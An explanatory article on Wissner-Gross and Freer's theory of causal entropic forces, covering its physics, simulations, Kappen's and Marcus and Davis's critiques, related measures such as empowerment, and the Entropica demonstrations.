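# Alex Wissner-Gross: causal entropic forces and his views on AI

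## Alex Wissner-Gross and the equation for causal entropic forces

Alexander Wissner-Gross is an American physicist, computer scientist and investor, known chiefly for a theory that connects intelligence with entropy. Entropy measures how many possibilities a system has and how evenly probability spreads over them. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, a five-page letter in *Physical Review Letters*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed that a system can come to act intelligently if a force keeps pushing it towards situations that leave many different futures open. They called this a causal entropic force and gave an equation for it.

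Wissner-Gross graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003 with bachelor's degrees in physics, electrical engineering and mathematics. He earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 2007 for work on programmable surfaces, according to Harvard University's *Alex Wissner-Gross*. When the letter appeared, he was a fellow of Harvard's Institute for Applied Computational Science and a research affiliate of the MIT Media Laboratory. In *AWG CV*, he lists the companies he founded, including Gemedy (2011), which makes "intelligent government systems", and the investment firm Reified (2019). In September 2026 he and two partners, Matt Pines and Alex Klokus, launched Physical Superintelligence, which builds AI systems for physics research. On his website, in *Dr. Alexander D. Wissner-Gross*, he claims 26 granted patents; seven of the 26 entries listed there are issued patents,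 and the rest are applications or provisional filings.

His co-author, Cameron Freer, is a mathematician who had moved from the University of Hawaii at Manoa to MIT by the time of publication. The two had written a paper in 2010 on trading between exchanges so far apart that the speed of light matters. One of the provisional filings, from 2012, covers a "causal entropy engine" and is in Wissner-Gross's name alone.

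### Entropy and the ordinary entropic force

Surprise is a good way into entropy. An outcome that was certain to happen teaches an observer nothing, and an unlikely one teaches a good deal. In the lecture notes *Thinking Quantum* (2018), the information in an outcome of probability p is −log p, and the entropy is the average of that quantity over all the outcomes:

S = −Σ p ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means "add up over every outcome". A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none. When n outcomes are all equally likely, the formula becomes ln n, so finding the entropy only requires counting the outcomes. Physicists multiply the result by a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant (kB), which gives it units of energy per degree of temperature.

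Entropy can produce a force. The standard example, which Verlinde (2010) describes in *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton*, is a polymer, a long molecule made of many short links. Each link turns freely, and every arrangement has the same energy, but far more arrangements leave the molecule coiled than stretched out. In a warm liquid, random knocks keep shuffling the links, so the molecule nearly always ends up coiled. Anyone who pulls the two ends apart feels a force pulling them back together.

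A simple example is a chain of four links, each of which can point only left or right. One arrangement stretches the chain fully to the right, four leave its far end two links to the right of its start, and six bring the ends together. The entropies are ln 1 = 0, ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 6 = 1.79. The force acts toward higher entropy, so it pulls the ends of a stretched chain together.

Physicists call one complete arrangement of the links a microstate. A macrostate is a whole group of arrangements that look alike from outside, such as all those with the ends two links apart. The entropic force is then

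F(X₀) = T ∇S(X), taken at X = X₀

where X stands for a macrostate, X₀ for the one the system is in now, S for entropy and T for the temperature of the surroundings. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) means the slope of S, in the direction in which S rises fastest. As Verlinde points out, two features give an entropic force away: it points towards higher entropy, and it grows in proportion to temperature. Hotter surroundings knock the links about harder, so the chain pulls harder.

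### From present arrangements to future paths

The polymer's pull depends on the arrangements open to it at this moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the form of the equation but counted paths instead of arrangements. A path is one complete course the system might take from now until a set future time, and the length of that period is the time horizon, τ. They grouped paths that start from the same state, so each macrostate is a present state together with the possible futures that follow from it.

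The entropy of such a fan is the causal path entropy, the second equation in the letter:

Sc(X, τ) = −kB ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

This is the coin formula with paths in place of heads and tails. The present state is x(0), and x(t) is one path that begins there and runs until τ. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system takes this path, given where it starts. The integral sign and Dx(t) together represent a sum over every possible path, written as an integral because paths in continuous space vary continuously. The system is open to its surroundings, which disturb it unpredictably, so the probability of each path already includes all the ways they might behave. Sc is high if many paths lead out of a state and none is much more likely than the rest.

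The causal entropic force, the letter's fourth equation, follows the pattern of the polymer:

F(X₀, τ) = Tc ∇Sc(X, τ), taken at X = X₀

The force pushes the system from its present state X₀ towards neighbouring states with more diverse futures. Tc, the causal path temperature, sets how strong the push is. The modeller chooses Tc, whereas T in the polymer's case is the physical temperature of the liquid. Wissner-Gross and Freer stress that Tc and τ are the only two free parameters. That is true once the modeller has decided how the system moves and what bounds it, but those choices matter a great deal, as a small example will show.

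"Causal Entropic Forces" groups paths by where they start. Other physicists had previously studied the entropy of paths, but they grouped the paths by quantities such as an average over the whole journey. A force cannot act on an average over a journey that has not happened yet, but it can act on a system's present position. If the entropy rises to the left, for example, the force can push left now. The paper could therefore treat the slope of Sc as a force on the individual parts of a system, whereas earlier path entropies gave only an overall description of its behaviour.

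In *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, Hewitt (2013) compared the change, for lay readers, to Fermat's principle in optics, by which light travelling between two points takes the quickest route. The comparison conveys the shift of attention from the present moment to the whole route, but it misses that the causal path entropy of a state depends on all the paths that lead from it, rather than on a single best path.

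### A walker in a row of five cells

In a simple example, a walker in a row of five cells moves one cell left or right at each time step. The time horizon is two steps. Paths that leave the row don't count, and the remaining paths all have equal weight.

| Starting cell | Surviving paths | Number | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (end) | right-left, right-right | 2 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Second | left-right, right-left, right-right | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
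| Third (middle) | left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right | 4 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Fourth | right-left, left-right, left-left | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Fifth (end) | left-right, left-left | 2 | ln 2 = 0.69 |

Entropy rises from both ends towards the middle, so the force points to the middle from either side. The force is stronger near the walls because entropy rises by 0.41 from an end cell to its neighbour, but only by 0.29 from there to the middle. At the middle cell the two sides balance and the force is zero. The walker has no goal, and the force pushes it towards the middle because the walls cut off the fewest futures there.

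The horizon matters even here. With a horizon of one step, a walker has one surviving path from an end cell and two from each of the other three. Because the second cell and the middle cell have the same number of paths, the pull from one to the other disappears.

Equal weights are a simplification, because in the letter's equation the probabilities come from how the system moves, and some paths are more likely than others. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, restated the principle in the simpler form, with the same probability for every available future path. The chance of choosing an option is then proportional to the number of paths it leads to. Someone who faces two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to only one, takes the first door with probability 4/5.

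The rule about walls matters more. If a walker who steps into a wall bounces back and stays in the same cell, and this counts as an ordinary step, then every cell has four equally likely two-step paths, the entropy is 1.39 everywhere, and there is no force. The walls in the letter's simulations worked this way, and the physicist Hilbert Kappen objected in *Comment* (2013) that the force there should be zero.

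Wissner-Gross and Freer name three conditions under which the force vanishes. The first is translational symmetry, which means that the system moves by the same rules wherever it starts. If the row of cells were endless, with no wall to make one cell differ from another, four two-step paths would lead out of every cell, so the entropy would be the same everywhere. The second is a horizon that shrinks to zero, because a walker who looks no distance ahead has no futures to compare. The third is full determinism in the system and its surroundings. If a fixed rule dictates every step, each starting cell has exactly one path, which has probability 1, so the entropy is zero.

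### Turning the slope into an average of pushes

The equation for the force is hard to use directly because it requires the slope of a sum over every possible path. Most of the letter's mathematics goes into solving this problem for one class of systems, ordinary mechanical objects that move within a bounded region in contact with a heat bath (surroundings that hold a steady temperature, Tr).

The heat bath gives the object a fresh random kick at short, regular intervals, and between kicks the object moves deterministically. This makes the probability of a path a product of separate probabilities, one for each interval, and only the first of them depends directly on the starting position. The kicks follow a bell curve. If the intervals are short enough, the effect of shifting the starting point therefore depends in a simple way on the first kick alone. Putting these steps together, the authors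 arrive at their equation 11:

Fj(X₀, τ) = −(2Tc/Tr) ∫ fj(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

The letter j labels one coordinate of the system, such as the position of a cart on a track, and fj(0) is the first random push on that coordinate. The rest of the integral, with the minus sign in front, is the amount each path adds to the entropy. The force is an average of short-term pushes, each weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it opens up. Its strength depends on the ratio of the causal path temperature to the real one.

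The five cells also show this. From the second cell, one surviving path begins with a step left and two begin with a step right, so the average push is to the right. From the middle cell, two paths begin in each direction, so the pushes cancel. From the leftmost cell, both surviving paths begin with a step right.

A computer can apply the equation by simulating many random futures from the present state, noting how each one began, and pushing the system in the direction whose futures were most varied. The force acts only on selected coordinates, but the diversity of paths is measured across the whole system, including objects that the force never touches. A disk under causal entropic forcing can therefore increase that diversity by freeing another disk, because the second disk's new freedom of movement counts towards the total. The simulations of tool use depend on this effect.

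### The sources of the idea

Wissner-Gross and Freer open their letter with the work that inspired them, including the causal entropic principle from cosmology, which Raphael Bousso and three colleagues proposed in 2007. Cosmologists want to know why the cosmological constant, which describes the accelerating expansion of the universe, is so much smaller than quantum theory suggests it should be. One kind of answer is that the constant varies from region to region of a multiverse, and that observers find themselves in regions where observers can exist. This approach requires an estimate of how many observers a universe has. As *Curvature Constraints from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2009) explains, Bousso's group used the increase of entropy as a stand-in for observers, and weighted each possible universe by the entropy produced within a causal diamond, the region that a single observer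 could both influence and receive signals from.

Causal entropic forces draw on Bousso's causal entropic principle more loosely than the similar names suggest. Bousso's principle uses entropy as a marker of where observers are likely to be, not as a force. Wissner-Gross and Freer went from the idea that entropy accompanies intelligence to the claim that a push towards entropy produces it.

They also cite work in geoscience which proposes that planets, and perhaps life, develop in ways that maximise entropy production, the rate at which a system generates entropy. Here too the letter departs from its sources. Its introduction describes the new force as maximising entropy production all the way to the horizon instead of greedily at each instant, but the causal path entropy is a different quantity, which measures how widely probability spreads over possible paths. For example, a speck of dust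 drifting in still water at an even temperature has a great many possible paths but, on average, produces no entropy.

The last precedent is the game of Go. By 2012 programs had begun to beat strong human players, and "Causal Entropic Forces" describes those programs as "maximizing accessible future game states". This description is generous, because the programs of that period relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random continuations and favours the moves that most often lead to a win. Keeping options open often helps a player to win at Go, but the programs counted wins, not options. They resemble the causal entropic force in their method, since in both cases the present move depends on a sample of the futures that could follow it.

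### What the letter derives and what it conjectures

Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed the force equation by analogy, replacing ordinary entropy with path entropy. No known law of physics requires a pendulum or a crow to follow it. Assuming the force exists, they derived equation 11, for mechanical systems in a heat bath, and the three cases in which the force vanishes. They then applied the force to four simulated systems and reported behaviour resembling balance, tool use and cooperation.

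The analogy with the polymer has an important weakness. The polymer's pull comes entirely from the knocks that heat gives the molecule at each moment, but a causal entropic force depends on paths that the system has not taken and mostly never will, so something has to work out those paths before the force can act. In the simulations, a computer did this. For living things, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent might learn a model of its world and estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from that model. This is a reasonable guess about how a mind could work, but it requires the agent to have a good deal of intelligence (a learned model and the ability to run it forward) before the force has any effect.

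The authors are cautious about intelligence in general. They call the letter a "first step" towards a physical relationship between intelligence and entropy, and write that causal entropic forces "might be used" as the basis of a general, "and potentially universal", model of adaptive behaviour. They picture agents competing to "consume future histories" as living things compete for material resources. In a closing paragraph they go further, suggesting that the idea could lead to a new definition of wealth, a generalised theory of gravity and a measure of the sophistication of whole planetary ecosystems, but they give no calculations for any of these.

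The universal claim is also the converse of what the simulations can show. A simulation can show that this force makes a simple system behave adaptively. Finding out whether animals and people behave adaptively because they follow such a force, or anything close to it, would require measuring them, and the letter reports no such measurements.

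## What the simulations showed and how other researchers tested the theory

### Four simulated systems

The letter's simplest simulation resembles the row of five cells. Wissner-Gross and Freer put a particle in a two-dimensional box, applied the force to its motion in both dimensions, and found that it moved to the centre. Random knocks alone, as in ordinary diffusion, would bring the particle's average position towards the centre over time, but its most likely position would stay where it began.

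In the next simulation, a pole hung from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with small wobbles that Wissner-Gross and Freer likened to the swaying of a standing person. They explained informally that the cart can easily tip an upright pole to any other angle, so more futures are open than when the pole hangs down. A whirling pole would also pass through every angle, but it would tend to keep turning the same way, which rules out many other motions. Earlier work had shown that random shaking can help keep an inverted pendulum upright. In this simulation, the noise that mattered was in the possible future paths, and it raised the pole as well as steadying it.

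The other two simulations are based on puzzles that biologists set for animals. In tests of tool use, a crow or a chimpanzee has to use one object to reach another in a confined space. In the simulation, a large disk represented the animal, a smaller disk represented the tool, and a third disk represented the object, which was fixed inside a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. The force acted only on the large disk. The large disk struck the tool disk, which went into the tube and knocked the third disk loose. The large disk could then push the freed disk about, which the authors compare to play.

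In tests of cooperation, two animals have to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach. The letter's version has two large disks in separate compartments, each with a lightweight handle attached to one end of a string. The string winds round a bar that carries a target disk. The force acted on each large disk independently. The two disks lined up, pushed their handles down together and drew the target to where both could strike it.

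The authors designed this last puzzle to call for teamwork. They chose masses and drag that made pulling both ends at once far stronger than pulling one end or pulling the two ends at different times. They also started the disks at unequal positions, so that bad timing would pull the string away from one of them. The coordination is striking, but the theory made it easier, because both forces respond to the paths of the whole system and so served the same end, whereas two elephants might each want all the food.

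Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that these were the first successes on such animal tests by "a simple physical process". How much the force contributed depends on what would have happened without it. In the tool-use simulation, the disk had only one loose object around it, and that object fit the tube. A disk that only drifted might have hit it too. The letter gives no success rates, with or without the force, and refers readers to a supplement for its control experiments.

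Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems when the energy of the forcing, kBTc, was larger than the energy typical of the system's own motion, and the horizon τ was longer than the time that motion takes. For the cart and pole, these are the energy needed to lift the hanging pole and the time it takes to swing through a semicircle. A one-kilogram weight on a light one-metre rod takes about 20 joules to lift from bottom to top, and a little over a second to swing through a semicircle. For kBTc to equal 20 joules, Tc would have to be more than 10²⁴ kelvin, far hotter than the centre of any star. Tc has the units of a temperature, but the pole's surroundings could not supply it.

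### Kappen's objection

The letter's equation may not produce the force in these simulations. Kappen, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, argued that in systems of this kind the causal path entropy is the same from every starting state, and that the force is therefore zero.

His argument begins with the fact that the next state depends only on the present state and a fresh random kick. The entropy of the paths is then a sum of the entropies of the single steps:

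S(x₀) = s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + …

Each s is an average over the states the system could have reached by then. The kicks follow a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. For one coordinate, Kappen gives the entropy as ½ ln(2πν) + ½, where ν is the variance, a measure of the width. Gravity or a spring can shift the middle of the curve without changing its entropy. If the kicks have the same width everywhere, as Kappen says they do in all four simulations, every step adds the same amount of entropy, so the total does not depend on the starting state.

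This is why the force vanished from the five cells when the walls bounced the walker back into the same cell: each step adds ln 2, wherever the walker is. Other rules for the walls give other answers, as these two-step entropies show:

| Starting cell | Paths that leave the row don't count | Walker bounces back into the same cell | Walker rebounds into the next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
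| Second | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Middle | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the last column, a walker in the end cell who steps towards the wall rebounds into the second cell, where a step away from the wall would also have led. The two steps leave the same trail of positions, so entropy falls near the wall and the force returns. But the walker who rebounds travels farther in the same time, and so moves faster. If the record of a path includes speed as well as position, the two steps count separately and the entropy is again 1.39 everywhere. The letter defines its paths by position and momentum together, so Kappen's conclusion holds for its equation if the walls are elastic. A computer program that compares only positions could still produce a force.

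Kappen looked for ways round his own result. Absorbing walls would be one, because more paths end early if they start near a wall, much as in the first column of the table. Such walls could account for the behaviour of the particle in the box, but that behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. Kappen also notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer specify elastic collisions in every example. The letter's derivation requires only that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero, which is compatible with both absorbing and elastic walls.

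Another option is to make the time steps infinitely short. The path entropy is then no longer well defined, so Kappen suggests replacing it with relative entropy, which measures how far the probabilities of the paths differ from those under some reference motion. He shows that this amounts to the effort of steering the system from one motion to the other, a familiar quantity in control engineering. Relative entropy does depend on the starting state, so it might yield a force in all four systems. But he doesn't specify a reference motion in the letter, and the force would depend on which one is chosen.

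Finally, some variables might be hidden. The next observed state would then depend on more than the present one, and the path entropy would no longer be a simple sum. Kappen accepts that this might explain the tool and string puzzles, though not the particle or the pole, and he points out that the letter never mentions a need for hidden variables.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply, and several later papers on the force do not cite the objection. One of them may explain how a program could compute a force anyway. In *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (2019), Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza adapted the letter's equation and estimated the probability of each path from the area it covered. Their simulated paths bounced elastically off obstacles, which made the paths more compact, and the force pointed to places where paths could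 spread out. This is a sensible measure of the space available for movement, but it is not the entropy in the letter's equation. If Wissner-Gross and Freer's software used a similar shortcut, the simulated motion could be correct even if Kappen is right about the equation.

In a separate comment, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) claimed priority for the letter's main relations, which he had published in 2004 for a simpler model of particles that form an elastic body. His equations closely resemble the letter's, but they sum over a system's present states rather than its future paths.

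### Attempts to repeat the particle experiment

Programmers have published a few informal attempts to reproduce the particle in the box. In 2017 the GitHub user dyth started a Python version called *causal-entropic-forces*, which simulates random walks from the particle's position and works out where they tend to end. According to the project's notes, in November 2024 the code still could not "reproduce the experiment reliably" and the particle's step pointed the wrong way. The notes describe a step towards the most likely end point. Under the theory, the particle should step away from that point, so the fault may be only a wrong sign.

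An unsigned web page, *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, describes a repaired version of a third party's code. The program tries several first moves, follows each with random ones, and steers away from results that many of them share. With this rule, the particle moved to the centre and stayed near it.

Both programs compare where walks end rather than whole paths, so neither can settle Kappen's objection. The failed attempt is also weak evidence against the letter, because the programmer blames the code.

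### Groups that keep their options open

Mann and Garnett applied the idea to groups by extending their two-door example to eight agents who do not know which door leads to more options. The model averages over both possibilities, and in each one most agents take the same door, so the group tends to stick together. All eight choose the same door with probability 0.17, compared with 0.008 if each tossed a coin.

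They then replaced the doors with branching trees of unknown size, in which a branch may come to a dead end. The more likely dead ends are, the more strongly the group tends to agree. Without dead ends, an agent in the model who arrives after the others have chosen takes door A with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2), where A and B are the numbers who have gone through each door. If three have taken A and one has taken B, the newcomer takes A with probability 2/3. This is a form of Weber's law, by which people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences. Some studies of insects, fish and people support it, while others have found sharper responses, which Mann and Garnett suggest may build up from many small choices.

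Mann and Garnett report no new experiment in the paper. They see "no clear reason" why an individual should desire more varied futures. Instead, they treat the entropy as an observer's ignorance of what the agents will do later, and work out what that ignorance implies about the agents' choices now. Agreement between the model and real animals' behavior would therefore be poor evidence that a causal entropic force drives the animals.

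Hornischer and colleagues applied the causal entropic force to up to 800 round agents in a square 80 diameters wide. For each agent, they sampled random walks, treating the other agents as fixed obstacles, and pushed the agent towards more open space. When the walks reached only 0.8 diameters on average, the agents lay scattered at random. At 3.2 diameters they formed short chains, at 5.6 a labyrinth of longer ones, and at about 10 a pattern of roughly hexagonal cells. Agents in a chain have little room along the line but plenty on either side, so agents that avoid one another can still end up in rows. The researchers did not compare the patterns with measurements of real animals.

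In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated agents that formed chains without foresight. The agents moved at random into empty neighbouring squares on a square grid and stayed still while they touched at least two others. They gathered into long chains, which connected one side of the grid to the other once agents filled about 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% for randomly placed agents that never move. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force, although the stopping rule alone may explain it. The model shows that a chain-like pattern does not prove that agents look ahead, but it does not test causal entropic forces.

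### Empowerment and maximum occupancy

AI researchers had a similar idea eight years before the letter. Empowerment, which dates from 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, call the letter's proposal "a very similar action principle", but trace their own to psychology and evolution instead of thermodynamics. They define empowerment as

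E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here H(S) is the entropy of the later sensor readings, H(S | A) is the entropy remaining once the actions are known, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a world without chance, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

The subtraction removes variation that the agent doesn't control. A boat in a storm has many possible paths, so its causal path entropy is high. But if its rudder and engine are broken, its empowerment is zero, because nothing the crew does affects where it goes. Salge and colleagues also tried empowerment in a simulated world of blocks, where agents with different bodies reshaped the terrain in recognisably different ways.

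Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, linked empowerment and causal entropic forcing mathematically. Their general formula measures how much a sequence of actions affects a later sequence of states. It gives ordinary empowerment if the agent acts throughout and only the final state counts, and a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing if the agent acts only at the first instant. For weak actions, the formula's value depends on how sensitive the system is to small pushes. A controller based on this value balanced inverted pendulums without any reward. An upright pole is very sensitive because a touch can send it either way. This explanation of why such a controller balances a pole is firmer than the letter's informal one, but it applies to a variant of the letter's force.

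The maximum occupancy principle, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposed, tells an agent to keep its own future actions and states as varied as possible. In the simplest version only the actions count, and the value of a state s is

V(s) = average of (H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …)

where each H is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later choices count for less. A dead agent has no choices left and adds nothing more to the sum, so an agent that follows the principle avoids starving without any instruction to stay alive. The causal entropic force has a fixed horizon and includes variety due to chance, while this version of maximum occupancy has neither feature.

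The differences affect behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, placed agents in a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners. Each step used energy, and an agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it held food. Agents that followed maximum occupancy often switched between the corners, depending on their energy and what they believed about the food. Agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one source, as did agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks both preferred states and information. All of these principles favour flexibility in some sense, but a success for one is little evidence for the others.

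In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) object that methods such as empowerment depend on which actions and readings the designer chooses to compare. The letter's results similarly depend on which objects its authors chose to apply the force to. Shah and Tiomkin's alternative favours states that the agent can control but in which small disturbances would grow quickly if left alone. With this as its only goal, a simulated humanoid stood up and stayed upright.

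A more basic problem is that maximising entropy need not keep an agent alive. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that agents in the maximum occupancy experiments avoid death because the model assigns it an entropy of zero. A real body decays when it dies, and its matter can then take up many more arrangements, so an agent that simply maximised entropy ought to favour death. Kiefer argues that a theory can prevent this only if it first distinguishes the agent from its surroundings and requires the agent to preserve that boundary, which is a constraint on entropy. Supporters of maximum occupancy can answer that they count the agent's actions by definition, but Kiefer thinks that dividing actions from states introduces the constraint.

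Causal entropic forces have the same problem, because the letter measures the diversity of paths over the whole system and gives the agent's survival no special weight. The simulations could not reveal this because their disks cannot starve, break or decay.

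## Claims made for the theory: Entropica, the TED talk and machines that seek control

### The Entropica video and the TED talk

Wissner-Gross claimed much more for the theory outside *Physical Review Letters*. He had named the simulation software Entropica and founded a start-up of the same name, whose website carried a demonstration video. On the day the letter came out, he told Inside Science, "we basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence" (*Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, 2013). According to the same article, his company was exploring uses in robotics, economics and defence.

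In November 2013 Wissner-Gross played the video during his talk *A new equation for intelligence* at TEDxBeaconStreet, an independent event. TED's editors later featured the talk. He showed a shortened form of the letter's equation, F = T ∇Sτ, and called it probably the closest thing to an E = mc² for intelligence that he had seen. He described intelligence as a force that acts "to maximize future freedom of action".

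That phrase changes the theory, because the letter's equation also counts variety that an agent cannot control. Empowerment is closer to what he described to the audience.

He also asked his listeners to imagine aliens who watch the Earth for billions of years and notice that, from about 2000, asteroids on course to hit it swerve or blow up before impact. The aliens would need a physical theory of the cause, and he claimed that finding one is the same problem as understanding intelligence. But they couldn't tell from the asteroids alone whether the Earth's inhabitants wanted varied futures or only wanted to stay alive.

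The video shows three of the letter's simulations (the pole, the tool and the rope) and four demonstrations that are not in the letter:

| Demonstration | Reported result | Details missing | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video game Pong | Entropica played successfully against itself | Scores, any other opponent | Gaming |
| A social network | It made new connections as friends lost touch, and kept the network well connected | Size of the network, how friendships lapsed, how well connected it stayed | Health care, energy, intelligence |
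| A fleet of ships | It found the Panama Canal and extended the fleet's reach from the Atlantic to the Pacific | The ships' task, their costs and speeds | Defence, logistics, transport |
| A simulated stock | It bought low and sold high, and its assets grew exponentially | How the price moved, trading costs, the size of the gain | Finance, insurance |

For all four, the narrator gives no time horizon, no rule for counting paths and no comparison with another program.

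The narrator's claim that Entropica could "even earn money trading stocks" sounds the most impressive, but the demonstration used a simulated "range traded" stock, whose price moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling. If the price swings between $10 and $12, anyone who buys at the floor and sells at the ceiling gains 20% each time, and after ten such trades has about six times the starting sum. This exponential growth depends on the price always turning back, which real share prices aren't guaranteed to do.

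It is also not obvious why a push towards varied futures should make money. Perhaps a richer trader has more options because it can afford more kinds of holding. But if the program counted the possible paths of the trader's wealth, it would rate a very unpredictable share above cash just for being unpredictable, which is an odd basis for what the narrator calls "risk management ability".

The ship example is easier to understand. A fleet that finds the canal gains a second ocean to move about in, so it heads for the canal much as the walker in the row of five cells heads for the middle. This behavior doesn't show that the fleet could deliver cargo on time. In Pong, a program that plays both sides also loses whenever it wins, so "successfully" presumably meant that the rallies were long.

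The narrator stresses that nobody gave Entropica a goal, and that it "simply decided on its own to balance the pole". But its programmers gave it the objective of increasing the diversity of future paths, and they chose the objects, the walls and the parts of the system that it could push. In a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, one reader suggested that a modeller could run a simulation, see where the disks ended up, and only then label them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. That is unfair to Wissner-Gross and Freer, who based their puzzle on existing animal experiments. The same reader also remarked that much of the intelligence lies in choosing which quantity to maximise, which is harder to dismiss.

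Other scientists were interested but cautious. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute told Inside Science that the paper was "provocative" and "not science as usual", but an honest attempt at very big questions. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, had some reservations and wanted to understand the mechanism behind the results. In a note to the paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer had promised to put their simulation software online, but the programmers who later tried to repeat the particle experiment worked from other code.

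Wissner-Gross does not appear to have announced a product or customer for Entropica, or its closure. His CV lists four other businesses that he founded but not Entropica, and his website did not mention it in August 2026. The 2012 provisional patent application for a "causal entropy engine" would have expired after a year unless a full application followed, and his list of patents includes none under that name. Entropica Labs, a quantum software company that Entrepreneur First lists as founded in 2018, is a different business with different founders.

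### Marcus and Davis, and Ball's answer

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* within weeks of its publication. In *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (Marcus and Davis, 2013), they called it the latest example of "the scientific hype machine".

Marcus and Davis objected first to the physics, which they called "make-believe". Gas particles in a real box do not gather in the middle, and no law of nature lets a cart balance a pole unaided. The cosmological ideas behind the letter concern enormous stretches of time, and Marcus and Davis saw no reason to think they govern single organisms. They also saw no evidence that causal entropic forces act on neurons or muscles.

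The science writer Philip Ball, who had written a friendly account of the letter, at first protested at this criticism. After watching the Entropica video, he defended the letter but not the video in *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013). He wrote that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed a rule that real systems may not follow, because it helps them find out which features of a system matter. He also thought the letter's rule was well motivated, since physicists already calculate the behaviour of light by summing over all its possible paths. He found the letter "quite soberly presented" and thought it rightly contained almost nothing about real animals and practical AI.

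Ball and his opponents hardly disagreed about the facts. Ball (2013) had already written in his first account that there was no real reason why the particles should obey the force, and that the researchers "just imposed that property". Davis suggested to him that they differed because of their professions, since a physicist may admire one short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want the theory that explains or computes the most and care little whether it is short. Ball agreed. His defence works if the letter is read as an exploration, but proposing a "what if" rule is not evidence that animals follow it.

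The video on the company's website described Entropica as an AI "that can reproduce complex human behaviors" and showed real animals using tools beside the simulated disks. Ball couldn't tell what the ships were supposed to be doing, and he wondered what use the tool puzzle could be to agriculture. He also asked whether Entropica had really made money or had only done well in a simple simulation. The narrator had called the trading "simulated", so the money wasn't real. When Wissner-Gross played the video at his talk six months later, the narrator still promised uses in agriculture and gave no further details of the trading.

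Wissner-Gross told Marcus and Davis by e-mail that his hypothesis offered a useful and "remarkably simple" model "for explaining sophisticated intelligent behavior" in people and other animals. Ball thought this could mean either that the force operates in animals or only that it offers a simple way to produce similar behaviour, as some mechanical models produce something like walking. The first reading better fits the word "explaining" and the talk, in which Wissner-Gross said that tool use, upright walking and cooperation "all follow from a single equation".

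Marcus and Davis also argued that no single principle could serve for everything from social networks to military deployment, because language, chess and stock trading each depend on different principles. That argument has held up badly, since one language model can now parse sentences, write software and do mathematics. But developers train such models on vast amounts of text and then reward good answers, so the models' success is not evidence for causal entropic forces. Marcus and Davis's standard for the theory was competitive performance on real AI problems, and Entropica's toy demonstrations fall well short of it.

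### Grapes and marriage

Marcus and Davis's most interesting objection is that ordinary choices can close off options without being stupid. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes rather than waiting forever to keep both options open, and people deliberately give up options when they marry. Marcus and Davis concluded that Wissner-Gross had handpicked cases that suited his principle, and that he could rescue it only by redefining what counts as an option each time.

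Wissner-Gross's general answer in his talk was that a system that looks far enough ahead will accept a temporary loss of options, which from outside looks like pursuing a goal. A traveller may go through a narrow tunnel to reach a wide range of places beyond it, and an investor may tie up money now to have more later. In the same way, he said, a chess player tries to win for the sake of things outside the game.

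This works quite well for the grapes. An ape that keeps waiting gets hungry and can soon do fewer things, so over a few hours, eating leaves it with more options than waiting. Grapes also give the ape more energy than cucumbers because they contain several times as much sugar. But a well-fed ape with plenty of other food gains hardly any options from the extra sugar, and may still want the grapes. A calorie-free sweetener would be a cleaner test because it provides no energy, and people still buy diet drinks.

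Marriage is a harder case because the result depends on how possible futures are counted. Suppose a single person has three possible courses for the coming year and a married person has one. With a one-year horizon, staying single leaves more futures open, by 3 to 1. Now suppose each of the single person's courses branches into two in the second year, while the married person's branches into eight because a couple can pool their money and raise children together. With a two-year horizon, marriage leaves more futures open, by 8 to 6. If the married person's course branches into only four, staying single leaves more open, by 6 to 4.

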